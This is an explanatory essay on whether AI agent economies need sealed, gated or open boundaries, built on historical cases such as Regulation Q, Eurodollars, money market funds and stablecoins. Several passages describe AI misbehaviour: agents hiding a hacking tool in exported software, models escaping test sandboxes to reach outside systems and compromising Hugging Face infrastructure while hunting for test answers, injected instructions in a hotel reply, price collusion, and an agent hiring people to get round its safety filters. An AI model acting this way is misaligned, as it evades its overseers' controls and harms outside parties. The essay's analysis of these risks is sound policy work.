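Regulation Q, which limited the interest American banks could pay, is a useful test of this model because the price gap changed greatly while the limits were in force. From 1933, federal law banned interest on checking accounts and required regulators to cap interest on savings. The caps hardly mattered at first. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that in 1955 Treasury bills paid about 1.75%, while banks could pay savers up to 2.5%. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5%, and although regulators often raised the caps, savers had more and more reason to move their money elsewhere.

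Banks tried to keep their customers with cheap services and gifts such as toasters and umbrellas. Starting in 1972, other firms offered market interest rates through money market funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in short-term loans to governments and companies.

The funds made the bypass worthwhile for small savers. Suppose the market pays 10% and banks may pay only 5%. A saver with $500 could earn an extra $25 a year from Treasury bills, but that isn't worthwhile if buying them takes $50 worth of time and fees. A fund with no minimum replaces that fixed cost with a charge of 0.5% a year on the amount invested, so the same saver keeps $22.50 of the $25.

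*Financial Market Deregulation* (1984), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, says that balances in these funds rose from $6.4 billion in 1978 to $150.9 billion in 1981. Regulators had tried to slow the outflow by setting different caps for different accounts, and the number of account types with caps rose from 2 in 1965 to 24 in 1979. The administration behind the chapter was removing the caps, so it had a reason to stress their failure, but the Federal Reserve's history gives a similar account.

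Interest rates seem to explain this leak better than growth in the banking system does. *Depository disintermediation and the equilibrium quantity of money market mutual funds* (1991) found that the widening gap between market and capped rates influenced the number of funds between 1971 and 1984. The leak also outlasted the caps on savings rates, which Congress phased out during the 1980s. The number of funds rose from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025).

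Banks and large companies had another bypass, the Eurodollar market, made up of dollar deposits at banks outside the United States. *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market* (Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong, 2022) describes how London's Midland Bank offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, more than American banks could legally pay. Midland sold the dollars for pounds and agreed to buy them back at a premium of 2.125%. The pounds therefore cost it 4% in total, less than the Bank of England's rate of 4.5%.

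Eurodollars also helped London banks get round Britain's 1957 restrictions on lending pounds to foreigners, by lending them dollars instead. Many accounts trace the market to those restrictions, but Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, used archives to date Midland's innovation to mid-1955. If so, the restrictions gave more business to an existing bypass. The market grew from $75 billion in 1964 to $264 billion in 1969, in 2020 dollars.

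### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart called this general pattern the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argues that any effective rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outside. An ineffective rule doesn't cause this shift, because firms have no need to avoid it.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, which Goodhart co-wrote, adds that regulated firms often follow their customers out of the regulated sector. Before the 2007 financial crisis, banks set up separate investment companies to do business that the rules made less profitable for the banks themselves. In a panic, money rushes back to the protected side, and firms outside have to sell assets quickly to pay the people leaving. The boundary can therefore make both the boom and the crash worse.

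Money market funds went through such a panic in September 2008. One fund lost money on loans to the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, and investors withdrew more than $400 billion from the riskier type of fund. The Federal Reserve normally lends only to banks, but it set up emergency lending to support the funds. American regulators later allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. Investors who expect such limits have a reason to withdraw before they take effect, and Federal Reserve History reports that the powers made things worse in 2020. New rules largely removed them in 2023.

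Agent markets could have a boundary problem even without a currency. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks may make agents slower and more expensive, putting safe ones at a disadvantage. If a checked agent charges 12 cents to translate a page and an unchecked one outside the sandbox charges 10, a customer with a million pages saves $20,000 by going outside. The researchers suggest safety certificates that let agents charge more. That would work only if customers valued the certificate at at least 2 cents a page, and many might not if the harm from a bad agent fell on someone else.

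Regulators can also extend the boundary to cover the substitutes. In the early 1970s, controls on Britain's main banks helped push property lending to "fringe banks" that the controls didn't cover. When property prices collapsed in 1973, the fringe banks did too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and a 1979 law brought all banks inside the boundary. But lenders can move abroad, as the Eurodollar market did, and an agent market can move more easily than a bank.

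Some movement across a boundary is harmless or even welcome. British regulators were relieved that foreign banks had financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office project, because British banks would not bear the losses. Likewise, if a sandbox exists to protect hospitals from faulty agents, agents leaving it to trade game items are a minor concern compared with agents leaving it to sell to hospitals.

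*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* therefore recommends putting the boundary where people have little reason to cross it. Another suggestion is to make rules strict only when the danger is high, so that firms gain less by avoiding them. A size limit can keep firms small enough to fail safely, though many will then stop growing just below it.

### Who wants the bypass to stay open?

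People who make or save money through a bypass have a reason to defend it. When regulators tried to restrict the accounting that let money market funds keep a fixed $1 share price, the industry resisted and won exemptions. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted the funds to hold reserves as banks did, but Congress refused. By then the funds had millions of dollars in fees at stake, and their customers were voters.

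Small banks and mortgage lenders lobbied to keep the caps because they feared paying more for deposits, while large banks wanted to compete for them. The deciding complaint was that the caps were unfair to small savers, since wealthy savers could more easily get market rates. A bypass that only some people can use may therefore create pressure to open the boundary for everyone.

A similar dispute now concerns stablecoins. The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest, partly to stop people from moving their deposits out of banks, but crypto exchanges found they could pay it instead. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, acknowledged in its draft rule that issuers might use third parties to avoid the ban (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

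The OCC's draft would have presumed such arrangements illegal unless the companies showed otherwise. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, argued that this went further than the law, and the final rule in October dropped the presumption. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains that exchanges can't pay customers just for holding or using stablecoins, but the OCC will judge other activities case by case. One likely example is paying people who deposit stablecoins in a pool that others use for trading.

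The American Bankers Association objected that the rule would preserve the status quo for crypto platforms. It had an interest in the outcome, because banks compete for the same deposits. Under a bill stalled in the Senate, if small banks lost too many deposits, regulators could ban payments they had previously allowed. That might limit the damage, but by then exchanges and their customers would have more to lose from a ban and would probably fight it harder.

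### The leakage problem

Even with every bypass closed, harm could still escape through the official channels that make an agent market useful. Tomašev and colleagues are especially worried about "capability exfiltration", in which a dangerous ability developed inside the sandbox gets out.

For example, if agents write software for outside companies, the sandbox has to let programs out. A group of agents could hide a hacking tool in one of them. The tool would leave through the same channel as an ordinary order, so nobody would have to smuggle anything or sell a credit illegally. Blocking all programs would stop this, but it would also remove the reason for the market.

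More trade leads to more leaks even if the checks stay equally good. Suppose the market sells 100 programs a day, one in 10,000 contains something dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous program gets out about once every 1,000 days. If sales grow to 100,000 a day, one gets out about every day. To return to one every 1,000 days, the reviewers would have to catch 99.99% of dangerous programs while checking 1,000 times as many programs.

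The trade-off is less severe for some channels than for others. A hotel booking needs only a name, some dates, a room type and a price, which leaves little room for a hidden program. A channel that carries software is much harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing several market designs on narrow, controllable uses first, which would help find channels that carry a lot of value and little danger.

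A channel can also exist by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had reached real outside systems through a misconfigured test environment.

### Why no single market can close the boundary

An operator that wants a closed boundary also has to worry about what other operators do, because permeability depends on many actors' choices and no single actor controls it. On this point, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 1973 work by the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how individual choices can add up to a result nobody wanted.

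For example, ten similar agent markets might each choose between keeping their credits closed and letting owners cash out freely. Using invented numbers, a market that opens attracts $270,000 of profit a year from the other nine, or $30,000 from each. Opening also makes a wider crisis more likely, and that added risk costs each of the ten markets an average of $50,000 a year.

A market therefore gains $220,000 a year by opening, whatever the others do. But if all ten open, each wins $270,000 from the others and loses $270,000 to them, so none gains business. Each also bears the $50,000 risk ten times over, which leaves it $500,000 a year worse off than if all had stayed closed. If one market then closed on its own, it would lose $270,000 a year and save only $50,000.

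An agreement among the ten markets could solve this, but each would gain by breaking it, and an eleventh market could open outside it. A law could bind all the markets within one country. Tomašev and colleagues think a closed economy is hard to design because coordination is difficult, and that an open one is likely to emerge by default for the same reason. They also call permeability a controllable design choice. These claims are consistent only if a group, such as a government or an alliance of large operators, has that control.

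Even an operator with a monopoly would not fully control how permeable the boundary is. It chooses the rules, but what its users do also affects permeability in practice, as outside trading in Valve's Counter-Strike items showed.

### What do the boundaries that held have in common?

Some of the cases already described suggest that growth does not always open boundaries. The caps on American savings accounts caused little trouble for about three decades. Malaysia's controls produced no black market in dollars. Bank WIR has never redeemed its currency for francs, and RuneScape's trade limits made gold much harder to sell.

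In each case, crossing the boundary brought little profit. American savers had nothing to gain while market rates were below the caps. Malaysia allowed payments for trade, which removed much of the need to get around the boundary, and it could order every bank to block other payments. WIR members lose perhaps a third of the currency's value when they convert it into francs by reselling goods. RuneScape kept each transfer so small that delivering a large order took weeks.

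The strictness of the written rules explains less about how much an economy leaks. Gold farming was against the rules of most games and still became a large business. The American ban on interest for checking accounts lasted until 2011, but by the 1980s it affected only businesses, because households had interest-bearing accounts that worked in much the same way.

The cases where the boundary held are weaker evidence. WIR is small, the evidence on Malaysia covers a short period, and RuneScape dropped its limits because players hated them. Some leaks may also have gone unnoticed. The best-supported version of the claim is therefore that boundaries leak as the total profit from crossing them grows. Economic growth usually increases that profit, but a wider price gap can increase it without growth, and a high enough cost per crossing can prevent that increase.

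### Do capable agents make bypasses or detection cheaper?

Capable agents could lower the broker's costs by finding buyers, writing the contracts and disguising the transfers. If they cut the set-up cost from $40,000 to $4,000 and the running cost from 20 cents a credit to 5, the bypass would break even at about 7,300 credits instead of 100,000, so even quite small markets would attract brokers.

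Tomašev and colleagues propose detection software that analyses the whole network of transactions. It might flag circular payments, or supposedly independent agents that always charge the same price. Tacit collusion on prices would still be hard to prove, because programs can learn it just from one another's behaviour.

Automated detection can also produce too many false alarms to act on. Suppose agents make 10 million transfers a month and 10,000 of them are part of a bypass. Software that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of honest transfers would flag 9,000 bypass transfers and about 99,900 honest ones. Only about one flagged transfer in 12 would be part of a bypass, so an operator that froze every flagged transfer would mostly freeze honest ones.

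Lower costs also mean the operator has to catch more of the transfers to make them unprofitable. Suppose it confiscates every bypassed credit it finds. The original broker spends 60 cents to earn $1, so it loses money once the operator catches more than 40% of the credits. A broker using agents spends only 45 cents, so the operator has to catch more than 55%.

A penalty can make up for a lower catch rate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds they acted maliciously or negligently. If a similar bond covered illegal sales, and the broker lost both the credit and $1.75 of the bond for each credit caught, catching 20% of the credits would be enough to remove the profit. But the operator would have to be fairly sure of its evidence before taking that much from anyone.

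Agents will probably help operators detect bypasses most when the evidence is on the operator's own ledger, and help people carry them out most when it isn't. For example, better software wouldn't show the operator Ben's $50 payment to Ana. Ben's bank can see the payment but has no reason to connect it to a computing cluster.

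## What are the arguments for a sealed, a gated or an open boundary?

A sealed boundary prevents useful trade, an open one provides no protection, and a gated one costs money to run and gives power to whoever runs the gates. Some people would rather govern agents inside existing markets than build a separate agent economy.

### Sealed: a failure costs nobody outside

In a sealed market, researchers can start a bank run among agents or release a swindler, then reset the market and try a different rule. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when agents exploit one another in an impermeable sandbox, the damage stays inside, while the same behaviour in a permeable one is real fraud. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that full insulation would give robust protection if an AGI emerged inside and tried to get its abilities out.

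*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) argues that an agent should try its options in a simulated economy and choose the best before acting in the real one. For example, a purchasing agent could check whether ordering 10,000 chairs at once would push up the price.

Sealed worlds also make causes easier to trace. Regmi and colleagues could follow all the money in their simulated town, which was not possible in the closest earlier simulations. Zhang and Shang value closed worlds because they show how agents behave under their own constraints, not just how well they imitate people.

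These are all arguments for sealing a test. It is hard to find anyone who wants to seal a working economy permanently, since people outside would earn nothing from it.

Passing a sealed test is weak evidence that an agent will behave well in an open market, but an agent that cheats in or crashes a simulated market has shown a fault, however it might behave outside. High-risk sectors could therefore use sealed tests to reject agents without treating a pass as enough for approval. Ruan similarly proposes that each agent be certified before entering the market.

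A sealed boundary can also fail, and the agents that most need to be tested behind one may be the most able to escape. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that OpenAI reported in July 2026. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, so an ordinary trading agent might be less likely to try this.

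### Gated: keep the trade and control the crossings

Tomašev and colleagues prefer gates because they want agents to do useful work without exposing everyone to every failure. They also see a separate market as a chance to create a "mission economy", in which agents would earn currency for progress towards a public goal. For example, a city could pay credits to agents that cut the fuel its delivery vehicles use. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge critics who say such missions oversimplify problems, pick winners and rely too much on top-down control. Agents chasing a fuel target might stop delivering to distant neighbourhoods.

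They also argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful AI system, because overseers can see transactions but can't easily read what happens inside a model. Brunnermeier is less hopeful, arguing that if one AI trader is hard to understand, the combined behaviour of many is harder still. Both could be right, since overseers could have a complete record of trades and still not know why a price collapsed.

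Brunnermeier still recommends something similar for finance, in case AI traders become too hard for people to understand. One trading venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another would handle fast trading dominated by AI. This would make markets less efficient in normal times, but people could keep trading if the AI venue failed.

One objection to gates is that somebody has to control them. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies through a constitution, lets a team of five change the constitution's settings by majority vote, so three people could change the rules for a very large market. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't settle who governs the five, and warns that an operator could use a tidy audit trail to make a harmful market look respectable.

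Tomašev and colleagues would spread this power among several independent overseers and suggest that licensed private auditors could compete to certify agents. But owners might choose the most lenient auditor, so a public body would still have to check the auditors.

Gates may also check the wrong thing. Baxi argues that people often use benchmark scores to decide what an agent may do, but these scores measure its ability in ideal conditions, not whether it respects its limits when someone feeds it false information. Brunnermeier warns that human approval can fail too, because people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. If they can't understand an action, they can be blamed for approving it but have no control over it.

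All these checks cost money, and owners may move to a cheaper market that doesn't have them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that international agreements could prevent safe havens, but countries competing over AI would have to agree on them first.

### Open: competition and independence

The economic case for an open boundary is that a gated one can protect established businesses. If a sandbox admits only approved hotels, a new guesthouse has to satisfy the operator before it can take bookings there, and the operator can charge for entry. With an open boundary, any assistant could deal with any hotel, and users could switch assistants without losing access to hotels.

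Some arguments for openness come from people who don't advocate full openness. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to make shopping much easier by researching products and checking prices. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic study by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner controlling most of the cars could not find a plan that both suited each participant and withstood competition. In that case, the best result for everyone required decentralised competition.

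Markets could still become uncompetitive under an open boundary. Assistants choosing among millions of sellers would need a way to rank them, and whoever did the ranking could sell the top places. Hadfield and Koh also point to evidence that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high, including in Germany's petrol market. They suggest that firms run by AI agents might grow far larger than human firms, because agents could coordinate more easily. Supporters of openness can reply that competition law already covers monopolies and that a gate operator would be one more monopoly to police.

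*The Agent Economy* argues for openness based on what agents need. Banks ask for identity documents that agents can't have, and people can't approve millions of payments each worth a fraction of a cent. The paper therefore proposes that agents own wallets, join markets without permission and pay for their own computing and electricity, arguing that they will otherwise remain tools.

Many people would prefer AI agents to remain tools. An owner can already open a wallet, set a budget and let an agent make small payments alone, so solving the practical problems doesn't require an independent agent. The paper itself warns that an independent agent with money could hire people to do harmful things that its safety filters prevent it from doing.

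The paper proposes several restrictions. Smart contracts could let an agent buy computing time but not human labour, and safety bodies could halt a dangerous agent. The paper also proposes "human-only" zones for some services and progressive taxes on the surplus that agents generate. Even this proposal makes the boundary gated rather than fully open, because it limits what agents may buy from people.

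### No separate economy: govern agents where they trade

Hadfield and Koh describe what it would take to fit agents into existing markets, though they raise open questions and don't argue against sandboxes. They note that markets already depend on legal identity, and that agents have nothing equivalent. An American firm, for example, has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it.

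One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This would rely on existing courts and would not block useful trade. But few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and it is hard to foresee what an agent will do when told to "go make $1 million".

Another option is to let people sue an agent in its own name, as they can sue a company. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If it owned $5,000 and caused $50,000 of damage, its victims would be $45,000 short unless the law also required insurance.

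Liability also comes after the harm, and it works best when one party is clearly at fault. Twenty agents might each act sensibly and still cause a crash together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This approach is easier to apply to agents working on a shared task than to unrelated agents that happened to react to the same price.

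Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents working in areas such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, and rules that would confine agents to approved platforms. Such rules would come close to a gated economy, but a licence applies to an agent wherever it trades, whereas a gate applies only to what crosses the boundary of one market.

### Critics of the sandbox proposal

Direct published criticism of the DeepMind proposal is hard to find. *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, urged economists not to neglect what is perhaps the most important problem in mechanism design, the study of how rules can lead self-interested participants to good outcomes. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on the proposal by adding a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe and which actions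 are penalized, so that following the rules becomes an agent's best option.

*The Agent Economy* does criticize today's agents as "sandboxed", but it means that they depend on companies' software and human intermediaries. The lack of critics is weak evidence that the proposal is right, because the proposal is only 15 months old and people who disagree may be building open systems instead of writing rebuttals.

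### Four ways to run a campus grid

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a university campus's energy grid as an early trial, and the same example can be used to compare the four positions. Suppose a campus uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day. Its solar panels produce 7,000 kWh, but 1,000 of those are wasted at midday, so it buys 4,000 from the local utility at 20 cents per kWh. Each building has an agent that decides when to charge cars and heat water.

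The agents can trade with one another to move 1,000 kWh of use to midday, which saves $200 a day. Buying the other 3,000 kWh from cheaper producers at 15 cents would save another $150. One day, a software fault makes some agents order an extra 5,000 kWh at an emergency price of 50 cents.

| Boundary | How the agents trade | Normal daily saving | Cost of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | They trade simulated electricity, based on past meter readings | $0 | $0 |
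| Gated | They trade credits on campus, and the energy office must approve outside purchases above 4,000 kWh a day | $200 | $500 |
| Open | They pay any producer in dollars from their own wallets | $350 | $2,500 |
| No separate economy | They pay any producer in dollars, and each agent has a department that answers for it | $350 | $2,500 |

An open boundary saves the campus $150 a day more than a gated one but loses it $2,000 more in each fault, so it is better for the campus if faults occur less often than about once every 13 days. If each uncontrolled fault also cost the neighbours $20,000, perhaps by overloading the local network, faults would have to occur less often than once every 147 days for an open boundary to be better for the campus and neighbours combined. The campus might ignore the neighbours' cost unless somebody made it pay.

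The two systems that use dollars differ in who pays for the fault. If the faulty agents had only $400 in their own wallets, the producers would be left $2,100 short. If departments had to pay the full $2,500, they would have a reason to test their agents first.

The gate has drawbacks that the table leaves out. In a heatwave, the campus might really need 6,000 kWh from outside, and slow approval could leave some buildings without power. The sealed version would show whether the trading rules can lead to a crash, but not whether students would accept cold showers after an agent sold their hot water.

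### Should the boundary differ by sector?

Tomašev and colleagues think decisions about permeability will probably differ by sector, with sealed tests first where the risk is high and perhaps no sealed tests where it is low. A bad hotel booking usually harms one traveller, and the hotel can refund it, whereas a bad electricity order could cut off a hospital within seconds and cause harm that money can't undo. The case for a tight boundary is strongest where harm is fast, hard to undo and likely to fall on outsiders.

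But agents don't always stay in one sector. A hospital's purchasing agent might order drugs, electricity and hotel rooms for visiting surgeons. If the strictest rules apply to everything it does, booking a room becomes slow and expensive. If each purchase follows the rules of its own sector, an instruction hidden in a hotel's reply could reach the same agent that orders the drugs.

Sector rules are also better suited to preventing financial contagion than to preventing the dangers of patchwork AGI, because checks designed for each sector could approve agents that are dangerous only in combination.

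### Can an open boundary close again?

Opening a boundary is less risky if somebody can close it quickly. Suppose an open market would earn $10 million a year more than a gated one, but has a 10% chance of proving harmful and costing $60 million a year until it closes. A one-year gated trial would show whether openness is harmful.

Waiting for the trial has an expected cost of $9 million, because there is a 90% chance of missing out on $10 million. Opening at once has an expected cost of $6 million if closing the market takes a year and $18 million if it takes three. Waiting is better if closing would take more than 18 months, assuming the trial's result is correct.

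Closing the boundary can be slow once the human economy depends on the agents. Brunnermeier calls the "kill switch" for AI trading partly an illusion, because automated traders account for most of the market's ready buyers and sellers. Switching them off suddenly could leave investors unable to trade and exposed to losses they had insured against. People could not quickly take over the trading, especially if they had lost the skill.

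His remedy is to keep the human venue running all the time. In an emergency, the regulator could switch off the AI venue and temporarily open the boundary so that essential trading moved to the human side. He compares this separation to islanding, in which part of a power grid disconnects and runs on its own. A campus could do the same if it kept engineers who could still balance the grid by hand, but it would have to pay them every year for a fallback it might rarely use.

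Gates can be hard to remove too. An operator that earns fees from them, or an owner whose certified agents face fewer rivals, has a reason to say the market isn't ready to open. Many agent payments already use digital dollars, so it is too late for them to start in a closed market. A closed start is still possible where agents don't yet trade, such as on most campus grids.

### Who gains from restriction?

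Workers have the clearest interest in a restricted boundary. Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of jobs perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. The workers' customers may have the opposite interest, since they pay less when agents compete.

Restricting the boundary could also limit the advantage of having a better agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rich people could buy more capable agents, which would win them better deals and make them richer still. Suppose a premium assistant costs $1,000 a year and saves its user 5% on purchases. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would gain $1,500 after paying for the assistant, while someone who spends $10,000 would lose $500. Giving each user the same allowance of credits would narrow this gap for shared resources such as computing time, but not for anything people buy with dollars.

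Gates can cost small sellers more per sale than large ones. A $5,000 certification fee adds 50 cents to each booking for an agent that handles 10,000 a year, and half a cent for one that handles a million. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues recommend adjusting disclosure rules to a firm's size.

People without agents are the hardest group to protect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their auctions would need additional mechanisms to account for these people, but don't specify them. A separate market for humans would only partly help. Brunnermeier expects that less sophisticated traders might move to venues that exclude AI, leaving fewer buyers and sellers in each market. People in the human-only market would be safer from agents but might get worse prices.

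On the campus, a student hall without an agent can't bid for midday power. The university could run a basic agent for the hall, or divide the $200 daily saving among all the buildings. If the campus opened its boundary instead, the hall would keep paying 20 cents per kWh while its neighbours paid 15.

Taxes could make up some of these losses under any of the four positions. *The Agent Economy* proposes spending its tax revenue on infrastructure for everyone, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend stronger unemployment insurance and other support. But a tax can compensate the student hall only with money, and the market would need its own rule to give the hall a turn at the midday power.
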